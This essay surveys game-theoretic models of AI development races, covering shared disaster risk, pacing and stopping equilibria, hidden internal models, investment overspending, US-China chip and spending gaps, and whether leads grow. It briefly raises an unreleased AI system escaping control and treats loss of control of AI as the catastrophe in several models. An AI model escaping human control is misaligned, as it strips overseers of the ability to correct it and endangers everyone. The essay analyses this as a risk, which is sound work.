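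Suppose two firms could build a powerful AI system. The first to build it gains 100 if there is no disaster, but there is a 60 percent chance of a disaster that costs each firm 100, whichever firm built the system. A firm that stays out while its rival goes ahead loses 60 on average. If it races with an even chance of being first, it faces the same expected loss of 60 but also has a 20 percent chance of gaining 100, so it loses only 40 on average. If each firm expects the other to go ahead, both therefore race, and their combined expected loss is 80.

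The firm faces the same expected loss of 60 whether or not it races, so the loss does not affect its choice. Racing would still improve its position by 20 if the disaster caused a loss of 1,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds this effect in a model of when rivals deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks). Because all players would suffer the catastrophe, its size does not deter any of them.

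The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If neither firm is building, a firm that starts alone expects to gain 40 and lose 60, so it does better to wait. The example therefore has two equilibria, one where both firms race and one where neither does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly disputes the view that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and is not in a state's own interest.

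Most of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can give up safety to gain speed. The winning team's safety choice alone determines the chance of disaster. Polborn explains in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that Armstrong and his colleagues mainly wanted to know how teams' information about their own and one another's progress affects safety. In their model, each team chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival that slows down.

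### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

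They also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI for a firm turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda gives the same reason as in the two-firm example: a firm that stays out would suffer from the disaster too, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make a disaster less likely, because firms can use them for safety work as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make a disaster more likely in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments to caution and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. A firm that credibly commits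 to going slower also gives its rivals a reason to slow down.

Polborn's 2025 model leads to a different conclusion about the number of rivals. Each rival chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the rival stronger in a Tullock contest, but a disaster follows if the least restricted technology passes an unknown threshold. A rival that is more careful than the least careful one becomes weaker without making anyone safer. All rivals therefore end up equally careless, at a level determined by the one that cares most about winning.

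For example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each of two rivals values winning as much as avoiding the disaster. A single developer would take no risk, but in the safest equilibrium between the two rivals, the chance of disaster is 14 percent at m = 1 and 62.5 percent at m = 10.

Polborn finds that rivals beyond the second make the race safer, because a slight gain in strength is then less likely to decide the winner. The paper's equilibrium condition, however, implies that a third rival makes the race safer only if the prize for winning is smaller than the loss from disaster. If the prize is ten times the loss, a third rival raises the chance of disaster from 29 to 34 percent at m = 1. Rivals in the 2025 model also have no budget to divide between safety and speed, so the model leaves out the shift toward speed that makes additional firms dangerous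 in the 2026 model.

### How far two firms go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop. Both advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops can't start again. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

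In their main example, which they call a score contest, the firms' shares follow the difference form, with technology levels in place of efforts. Four numbers describe the race:

- b is the rate at which the prize grows as a firm's own technology advances.
- g is the strength of rivalry, or how strongly a lead in technology affects the shares.
- h is the hazard rate at the start.
- k is the rate at which the hazard rate grows.

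When the firms are level, a firm that advances while its rival stands still increases its profit at the rate b + g/2. The b comes from a larger prize and the g/2 from a larger share of it. Stopping becomes worthwhile once the hazard rate, h·exp(kt), reaches b + g/2, which happens at

t = (1/k)·ln((b + g/2)/h)

If this comes out negative, the firms should stop at once.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race does not continue past this time in any equilibrium. After that, a firm would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped, so each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too.

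With b = 0.3, k = 0.4, h = 0.2 and a discount rate of 10 percent, the results are:

| Rivalry, g | Both stop at | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected profit, compared with no rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 58% | 87% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 78% | 69% |

The firms split the prize equally in every row, so neither gains from the rivalry. If they could commit to stopping together, they would stop at 1.0 whatever the value of g. At g = 1, rivalry therefore loses them 31 percent of what they could have had, even though development costs nothing in this model. They dissipate the prize by accepting a higher risk of disaster, rather than by spending on effort as rivals did in earlier contests.

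At g = 1, the firms could stop below the ceiling in equilibrium, but never below 1.9, where the chance of disaster is already 44 percent.

A more dangerous technology can make disaster less likely, because the firms stop sooner. If h doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 at g = 1, they stop at 1.7 and the chance of disaster falls from 78 to 63 percent.

### Transparency and trust

The ceiling holds only if each firm learns quickly that its rival has stopped. During any delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to the danger. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

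Fudenberg and Koh work out a case with a constant hazard rate of 1, in which a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and shrinks at 0.25 with its rival's. At a discount rate of 0.1, endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. This threshold assumes a very high risk, since a hazard rate of 1 means a 63 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the threshold falls to 7 units.

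Faster news rules out endless racing, but it also makes each firm prefer to stop second and keep a small lead, so both may keep racing past the ceiling. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay in news gets shorter.

Trust matters because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Suppose news takes 2 units of time on average and the other numbers are as in the case above. If each firm sees less than a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is an endless race. If that chance is between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop at once or never. If it is 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

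These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is so great that an endless race is worth very little. Trusting a rival doesn't protect anyone if that rival in fact never stops. If each of two firms has an independent 50 percent chance of being rational, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one is not, in which case disaster eventually follows.

Better monitoring can make cooperation harder. If each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, the two can agree to stop simultaneously as long as news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive. With faster news, the agreement fails because each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units, because a firm that stops first can then expect its rival to respond quickly enough.

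### Racing, pacing and hidden models

Firms can also slow down without stopping for good. In a second model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed v, while the firms can advance at any speed up to 1. They face no danger until the leading firm passes the threshold. A firm paces if it advances along with the threshold and races if it always goes at full speed.

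A firm's profit grows at rate u with its own technology and shrinks at rate w with its rival's. When both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 - v)(u - w), but they face the hazard. In the simplest case, where the hazard rate is constant above the threshold, three outcomes are possible:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | With u = 2, w = 1 and v = 0.5 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
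| Below (1 - v)(u - w) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 - v)u | Above 1 | Pacing |

Below the lower limit, both firms are better off racing. Above the upper limit, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between the limits, a firm gains by slowing down only if its rival slows down in response. At a hazard rate of 0.9, for example, pacing is worth 16 percent more to each firm than racing, but neither wants to slow down alone.

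Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If v rises from 0.5 to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so even a modest danger can sustain pacing. Stronger rivalry, w, reduces only the lower limit. When both firms race, they take profits from each other, so they gain less and have more reason to accept a common pace.

AI companies also use models internally before releasing them. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model becomes visible, and starts to bring profit and danger, only after a lag. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close, because both now advance at the same speed.

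With the same numbers, pacing cannot hold at a hazard rate of 0.5, however short the lag. It can hold with a lag of up to 0.2 units of time at a rate of 0.7, up to 0.6 at a rate of 0.9, and any length at a rate of 1 or more. During a lag of 0.6, a firm racing in secret could build enough of a lead to earn over 80 percent more profit than pacing would bring.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company. The case for disclosure may be stronger than in their model, because the model assumes that a system poses no danger before its release. If an unreleased system could escape control, secrecy would hide that danger as well as the firm's lead over its rivals.

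### A calibrated race between three labs

These examples show how the mechanisms work, but their numbers don't describe the AI industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer, taking its main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. The model applies the difference form to the labs' arrival dates to determine which one wins a commercial prize. A disaster at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

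| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the research share that would be best for the three labs together. Under it, they would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the loss from waiting. A racing lab would accept the same delay only for a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 offsets the loss from waiting, 0.5 arises because the lab ignores the danger it creates for the other two, and 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

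Gan stresses that the contest's large contribution follows mostly from the calibration, which assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research and then makes the contest intense enough to explain that share. The contest's effect on the chance of disaster also depends on whether it is removed first or last. Removing it first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs already take full account of the danger they create, removing it closes only the last 39 percent. The two figures average 65 percent, but the average falls to 44 percent if the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

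One lab's restraint lowers the chance of disaster much less than a common rule does. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of disaster falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

More safety work also helps less when labs expand their research at the same time. When all labs raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise their research share to 75 percent, and the chance of disaster falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4 percent.

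Gan finds that disaster becomes more likely with more labs, its chance rising from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that, at a given research share, the industry's total danger does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds its own danger, research shares can fall as labs are added, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

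If every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so labs would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When the assumptions change

In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, firms consider only the profits that a disaster would end. A disaster that mainly hurt outsiders and left the firms in business would therefore give them little reason to slow down. Pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

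*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard rate from rising further. Fudenberg and Koh find that a severe but constant danger then can't stop the race, because the firms face it whether or not they stop. In the score contest with g = 1, which ends at 3.5 if stopping removes the danger, the firms would never stop. If firms can resume development, the threat of a new race might support an earlier stop, but it might also sustain a race beyond the ceiling.

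All of these models assume that everyone knows how the danger depends on the firms' choices, but estimates of the danger differ widely. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of disaster at 75 percent for a takeoff at full speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, though these surveys do not cover the same scenario.

Such disagreement can start a race by itself. In the opening example, building alone is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 50 percent. If one firm puts the chance at 60 percent and the other at 40, the second will build and the first will then join in. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10 percent, which is still within the range of published estimates.

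Fudenberg and Koh include only two firms in both of their models, but they note that the argument for the ceiling extends to more. If five firms divided the prize by the same formula, g/2 would become 4g/5, because each firm would have more market share to take from others. At g = 1, the ceiling would rise from 3.5 to 4.3 and the chance of disaster from 78 to 89 percent. Each firm would also have to monitor and trust four rivals instead of one.

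Gan assumes that firms care only about profit, so real labs may take more or less risk than the model predicts. A lab head who fears dying in a disaster has more reason for caution than a shareholder who would lose only money, but a leader who believes that a rival would misuse AI may accept more risk to win. Gan also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the takeoff period. Counting that income could make delay more attractive, especially since labs can serve customers with computing power they don't use for research.

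### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies later signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

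The models explain how a company can race while sincerely asking for a rule that would slow it down. They don't show that the request is public-spirited, because a common rule that lowers the risk of disaster also raises the expected profits of the companies it binds. The Harris School of Public Policy quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying, similarly, that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety.

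The models are also consistent with the critics' concern. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer firms lower the risk, which gives established companies a safety argument for keeping newcomers out. None of these models measures what customers would lose through higher prices or fewer choices, so they cannot show that the extra safety is worth the loss of competition.

How a rule treats companies that are behind could help distinguish safety measures from measures that protect the leader. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up, and the two then continue at the same pace. A rule that made every company slow down equally would preserve the leader's advantage. A regulator might still have good reason to restrain followers, since each additional company near the frontier may add danger. But the leader would benefit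 from the rule whether or not it did.

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It does not limit the speed of development or set penalties. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from moving faster as it did before. Audits could lower the risk of disaster by improving safety work. They could also support a later agreement on pace if they revealed internal progress to rivals, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

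### How much AI investment is productive

Except for the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, these models of disaster largely ignore development costs, which are large for AI companies. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice as high. A broader count in USC Marshall's *Why “Inefficient” AI Spending May Power Future Growth* puts worldwide spending on AI infrastructure at about $1.5 trillion in 2025 and perhaps $2 trillion in 2026, or about 2 percent of world output.

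In *The AI investment race* (2026), Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, used a contest model to estimate how much of this investment is excessive. Firms in the model compete for a few dominant positions, so part of what each gains from investing comes at the others' expense. With cautious assumptions, they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or about three times as much if demand for AI responds less to price.

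By these estimates, between one third and two thirds of the investment is excessive. That would be about $250 billion to $510 billion of the roughly $760 billion forecast for the five US firms in 2026. Only part of this excess is wasted, because the additional data centres still produce something of value, though less than they cost. But overinvestment can also cause further losses. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that larger booms end in deeper busts, in which indebted firms have to sell specialised equipment cheaply.

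The evidence on what this investment produces is mixed. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS acknowledges that AI saves workers 20 to 50 percent of their time in studies of individual tasks. But USC Marshall reports that only about 5 percent of firms using AI see clear productivity gains. USC Marshall also describes research finding that companies that invested heavily in new technologies despite low returns often drove later growth, so poor early results don't prove that the money is wasted.

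Wachter and Wachter start from the investment and calculate that productivity must soon rise by a factor of about 2.7 if the last dollar invested just breaks even. They contrast their approach with that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who studied which tasks AI can perform and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

When companies compete for market share, their investment is weaker evidence that productivity will rise. Suppose a company spends 100 on data centres and gets 100 back, but a third of that comes from customers it takes from rivals. The company breaks even, although the investment creates only about 67 of new value. Competition for market share can therefore explain part of the spending that Wachter and Wachter attribute to a coming rise in productivity.

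## Whether trailing AI developers and states try harder

Contest theory makes opposite predictions about a company or country that is behind in an AI race. Under the paradox of power, it would commit a larger share of its resources than the leader, but under the discouragement effect it would cut back because it will probably lose.

A follower can commit a larger share of its wealth than the leader and still spend less than it would in an even race. Suppose a leader that owns 750 and a follower that owns 75 compete for a prize of 100 at m = 1, and each unit of the leader's effort counts three times as much as a unit of the follower's. Both spend 18.75, which is 2.5 percent of the leader's wealth and 25 percent of the follower's. In an even race, the follower would spend 25.

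Decisiveness affects whether the follower competes at all. If the slightest lead in effective effort won everything, the leader in this example could guarantee a win by spending just over 25, because the follower owns only 75. The follower would therefore spend nothing three quarters of the time. In the remaining quarter it would spend anything up to 75, so its average effort overall would be 9.4, half as much as before.

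Copying can raise or lower effort. If the follower copies methods that make its own work as effective as the leader's, the race becomes even and both spend 25. But if the loser can copy the finished product and so gets 20 of the 100, effort decides only who gets 80 and who gets 20, a difference of 60. Equal rivals would then spend 15 each.

If the follower owned only 10, it would spend all 10 and would spend more if it could. Someone who saw only the amounts spent might mistake its small budget for discouragement.

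### The leader pauses and the laggard races

AI developers can also try harder by taking less care, which a poor follower can do as easily as a rich leader. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this choice for two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. They call the leading state the frontrunner and the other the laggard.

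Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses takes full care, so its system is safe if it wins. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that people lose control of its system. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. Four quantities determine what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research progress and economic strength combined.
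- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and leaves the loser with 1 - W.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. It can exceed 1, in which case a disaster is worse than a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes a given lead count for less.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(-Δ/σ))

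This is the difference form, with capability in place of effort. A state that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its capability.

Take a gap of 0.2, uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1. The frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states do the same, but only 62 percent if the laggard alone races. With C = 2, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the frontrunner's first:

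| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.51 and 0.21 |
| Frontrunner races | 0.53 and -0.26 | 0.45 and -0.20 |

The laggard does better by racing and the frontrunner does better by pausing, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

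The two states choose differently because a state's carelessness matters only if that state wins. When the laggard races against a paused frontrunner, its chance of winning rises by 26 percentage points and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 5.7 percent. If the frontrunner then races too, its own chance of winning also rises by 26 points, but the chance of disaster rises by 9.3 points, to 15 percent.

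The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these ranges of C for all four outcomes:

| Outcome | States level | Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust: both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion: only the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.56 |

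By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, Preemption covers the widest range of costs when the gap between the states is about 0.13. At that gap, both states race for any cost C up to 3.1, and the laggard can just overtake a paused frontrunner by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues, however, describe Preemption as the dominant outcome when the states are nearly level.

A smaller prize for winning (W) makes the laggard more cautious. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 at a gap of 0.2, the laggard stops racing against a paused frontrunner once C exceeds 2.2 instead of 3.56. More uncertainty (σ) also makes the laggard more cautious, because cutting corners then improves its chances less. If σ doubles to 0.2, the limit on C falls to about 1.6.

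Subversion resembles the paradox of power in that the weaker side tries harder, but the laggard does so by risking a disaster rather than by spending a larger share of its wealth. The model also uses "pause" in an unusual sense, because two paused states still build superintelligence, and the frontrunner still wins 88 percent of the time. The model therefore compares careless development with fully careful development, and is less informative about a moratorium under which nobody builds the system. Each state also chooses only once, so a frontrunner that pauses can't resume when it sees the laggard racing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing it could.

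Nobody has measured the gap between real states on the model's scale, so the model can't show which outcome applies today. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a mutual pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and a 2023 US executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Also, in the model, the cost of a disaster matters relative to the value of winning, and progress in AI may have raised governments' estimates of both.

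### What a follower knows about the gap

A follower can't respond to a gap it doesn't know about. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know only their own capability with races in which they also know their rival's. Each state has a fixed capability and chooses how much safety to give up for better performance. The difference form converts the gap in performance into chances of winning, and the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster.

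When capabilities are secret, a weak state knows it is probably behind and cuts safety, while a strong one takes more care. When capabilities are public, states cut safety sharply if they are close in capability and compete less if they are far apart.

Even a follower that is certain to lose can make the leader reduce its safety level. Suppose that the better performer always wins, that a safe win is worth 1, and that a state gets 0.1 if its rival wins safely and nothing after a disaster. If the leader's capability is 0.45 higher, the follower is willing to reduce its safety level to 5 percent to win, so the leader has to reduce its own to 50 percent to stay ahead. The leader then always wins, but half of its wins end in disaster. It can keep full safety and still be sure of winning only if its lead is at least 0.9.

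Whether openness makes a race safer depends on decisiveness. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above 6. Their decisiveness parameter corresponds to k in the difference form, not to m in the ratio form. At a value of 6, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

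They illustrate the results with four historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, whose numbers were secret. By 1961, when the United States learned of its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had tried harder because it thought it was behind. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States, a close second, launched its own within four months.

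The other two cases concern restraint. Most countries that are openly far behind the nuclear powers have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing, and South Africa's secret nuclear programme prompted no race with its rivals. The four cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they were chosen to illustrate the model and don't test it. The treaty also offered its members civilian nuclear technology, so discouragement was not their only reason to join. The United States could respond to Soviet missiles on such a scale because it had the larger economy, an advantage most followers lack.

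Rivals in an AI race can test one another's released models, but they know much less about the models that a company uses only internally.

### Spending in the United States and China

The available figures suggest that China spends a smaller share of its national income on AI than the United States, whereas it would spend a larger share if the paradox of power applied to the two countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as US companies on AI chips in 2025.

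The US economy is only about 1.6 times as large as China's at market exchange rates, so US companies would have outspent Chinese ones on AI chips by about 1.6 to 1 if both countries had spent the same share of GDP. The actual ratio was 4 to 1, which means the share of GDP China spent was only about 40 percent of the US share. *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an opinion article in DC Journal, reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that shows a similar gap. Goldman Sachs expected Chinese cloud companies to invest $70 billion in 2025, when the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion.

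Individual companies show the same pattern. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Microsoft invested about $80 billion in AI in 2025, while Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. In their 2025 financial years, Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion and Alibaba's about $137 billion, so Microsoft invested about 28 percent of its revenue and Alibaba plans to invest about 13 percent a year.

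These figures do not show that Chinese companies are discouraged. They may want to spend more but be unable to buy the chips, because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without these controls. At that price, a spending ratio of 4 to 1 becomes a ratio of 6.4 to 1 in computing power bought. Estimates of the total US advantage in computing power range from five times, in *Why America Wins*, through seven, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, to nine, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

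A higher price can't by itself explain a spending gap of 4 to 1. In the contest for a fixed prize of 100 at m = 1, a follower that pays 60 percent more for each unit of effort still spends as much as its rival. Both spend about 23.7 instead of 25, and the follower's share falls to 38 percent because its money buys less effort. Other possible explanations for the gap include a shortage of chips at any price, a smaller budget or a prize that is worth less to Chinese companies.

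### Too few chips at any price

The evidence for a shortage of chips is strong. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It infers the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and combines this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. It estimates that the operating buildings have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

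That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The comparison is informative because Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though comparing two sites does not measure the gap between the two countries. They attribute Huawei's lag to export controls and note that China has abundant energy. Huawei is still building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100 chips by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

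*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. By this measure, Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main bottleneck is a fast type of memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

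Chinese companies have also gone to some trouble to get around the limits. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article based on press reports, describes smuggled Nvidia chips and rented computing power in data centres just outside China. This suggests that the companies are not losing interest. Their position resembles a corner solution, but in Hirshleifer's model the poorer side stops because it has used up its own resources. Here the leader's government limits what the follower can buy, so the follower may have money left that it cannot turn into effort.

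China as a whole is far from its spending limit. Its government could put a much larger part of national income into domestic chip production, although new factories would take years to close the gap. China's low spending as a share of GDP may also mean that it is competing for something else. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of the limits on them and partly because of government policy. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 review of official statements and investment that found no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. A country that mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy has less reason to match American spending on the most advanced models.

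### Why revenue is a poor measure of endowment

Brookings reports that Chinese AI start-ups also lack capital. Comparing companies' spending with their revenue can exaggerate how much harder a follower tries, because AI companies can also spend money they have not earned. Suppose the leader has revenue of 100 and the follower 20, and each spends 60. The leader spends 60 percent of its revenue and the follower 300 percent, which looks like a strong case of the paradox of power. But if investors would supply each with up to 200 more, their endowments are 300 and 220, and they spend 20 and 27 percent of those endowments.

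The discouragement effect can also occur among outside investors. Those who doubt that a follower will catch up lend it less or ask for a larger stake, so the company spends less even if its managers are as determined as ever.

SpaceX owns Colossus 2, the largest data centre, but its Grok models trail those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As a parent company with income from rockets and satellites, SpaceX can fund AI work from its other businesses, so its AI revenue is a poor measure of what it can spend. Owning the largest data centre is some evidence that a follower is trying harder, but it is not conclusive, because one site is not a company's total computing power and an owner can rent out capacity it does not use.

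The comparison between countries therefore does not clearly support either prediction. China commits a smaller share of its income than the United States, contrary to the paradox of power, but the limits on chips prevent a fair test. Chinese companies have kept building and have tried to get around the controls, which is evidence against a simple discouragement effect.

### The argument that leads grow

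How hard a follower should try also depends on whether it can still catch up later. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) presents an argument that it may not be able to. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to create more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one.

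A simple formula for such growth is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 - c·Y0·t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is time and c is a constant. Two economies that start at 60 and 40 and do not trade or copy each other develop like this:

| Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 120 | 60 | 2 to 1 |
| 600 | 100 | 6 to 1 |
| 6,000 | 118 | 51 to 1 |

With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would stay at 1.5 to 1.

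Trade weakens the argument, because smaller economies can combine into a bloc that grows as fast as a single large one. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind, and the United States now has about a quarter. Britain's weight in the world economy grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

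A lead in computing power could have a similar effect within AI research. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speed advantage is roughly the square root of the advantage in computing power, because research is hard to divide among many machines or AI researchers. Even so, without any copying, the US lab's lead would grow each year by almost eleven months of progress at its rival's pace.

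### Copying, theft and sabotage

Estimates of the actual US lead are much smaller than such growth would produce over several years. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at three to six months, and *America and China* puts it at six to nine. Copying is one possible reason the lead is so small. Parrack's figure may also be too high for earlier years, when AI contributed less to AI research, so extra computing power was less useful.

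Forethought considers copying by followers the strongest objection to its own argument. A leader has to make each discovery, while a follower often needs only to learn that something works and roughly how. Companies that sell access to an AI model also let rivals train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer, and keep blocking them against the wishes of competing companies.

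A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that copying could become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could work among them. A lead of months might then be enough. But if software progress levelled off before the leader had built many new factories, followers could still obtain equally good AI and catch up during the slower industrial expansion.

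*Against racing to AGI* questions whether even the best AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning the power to take control over all others. That may require a large lead, not just being first. For example, a state with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. Followers can also prevent a large lead by stealing a finished model. The paper places AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 protects against the best-resourced governments.

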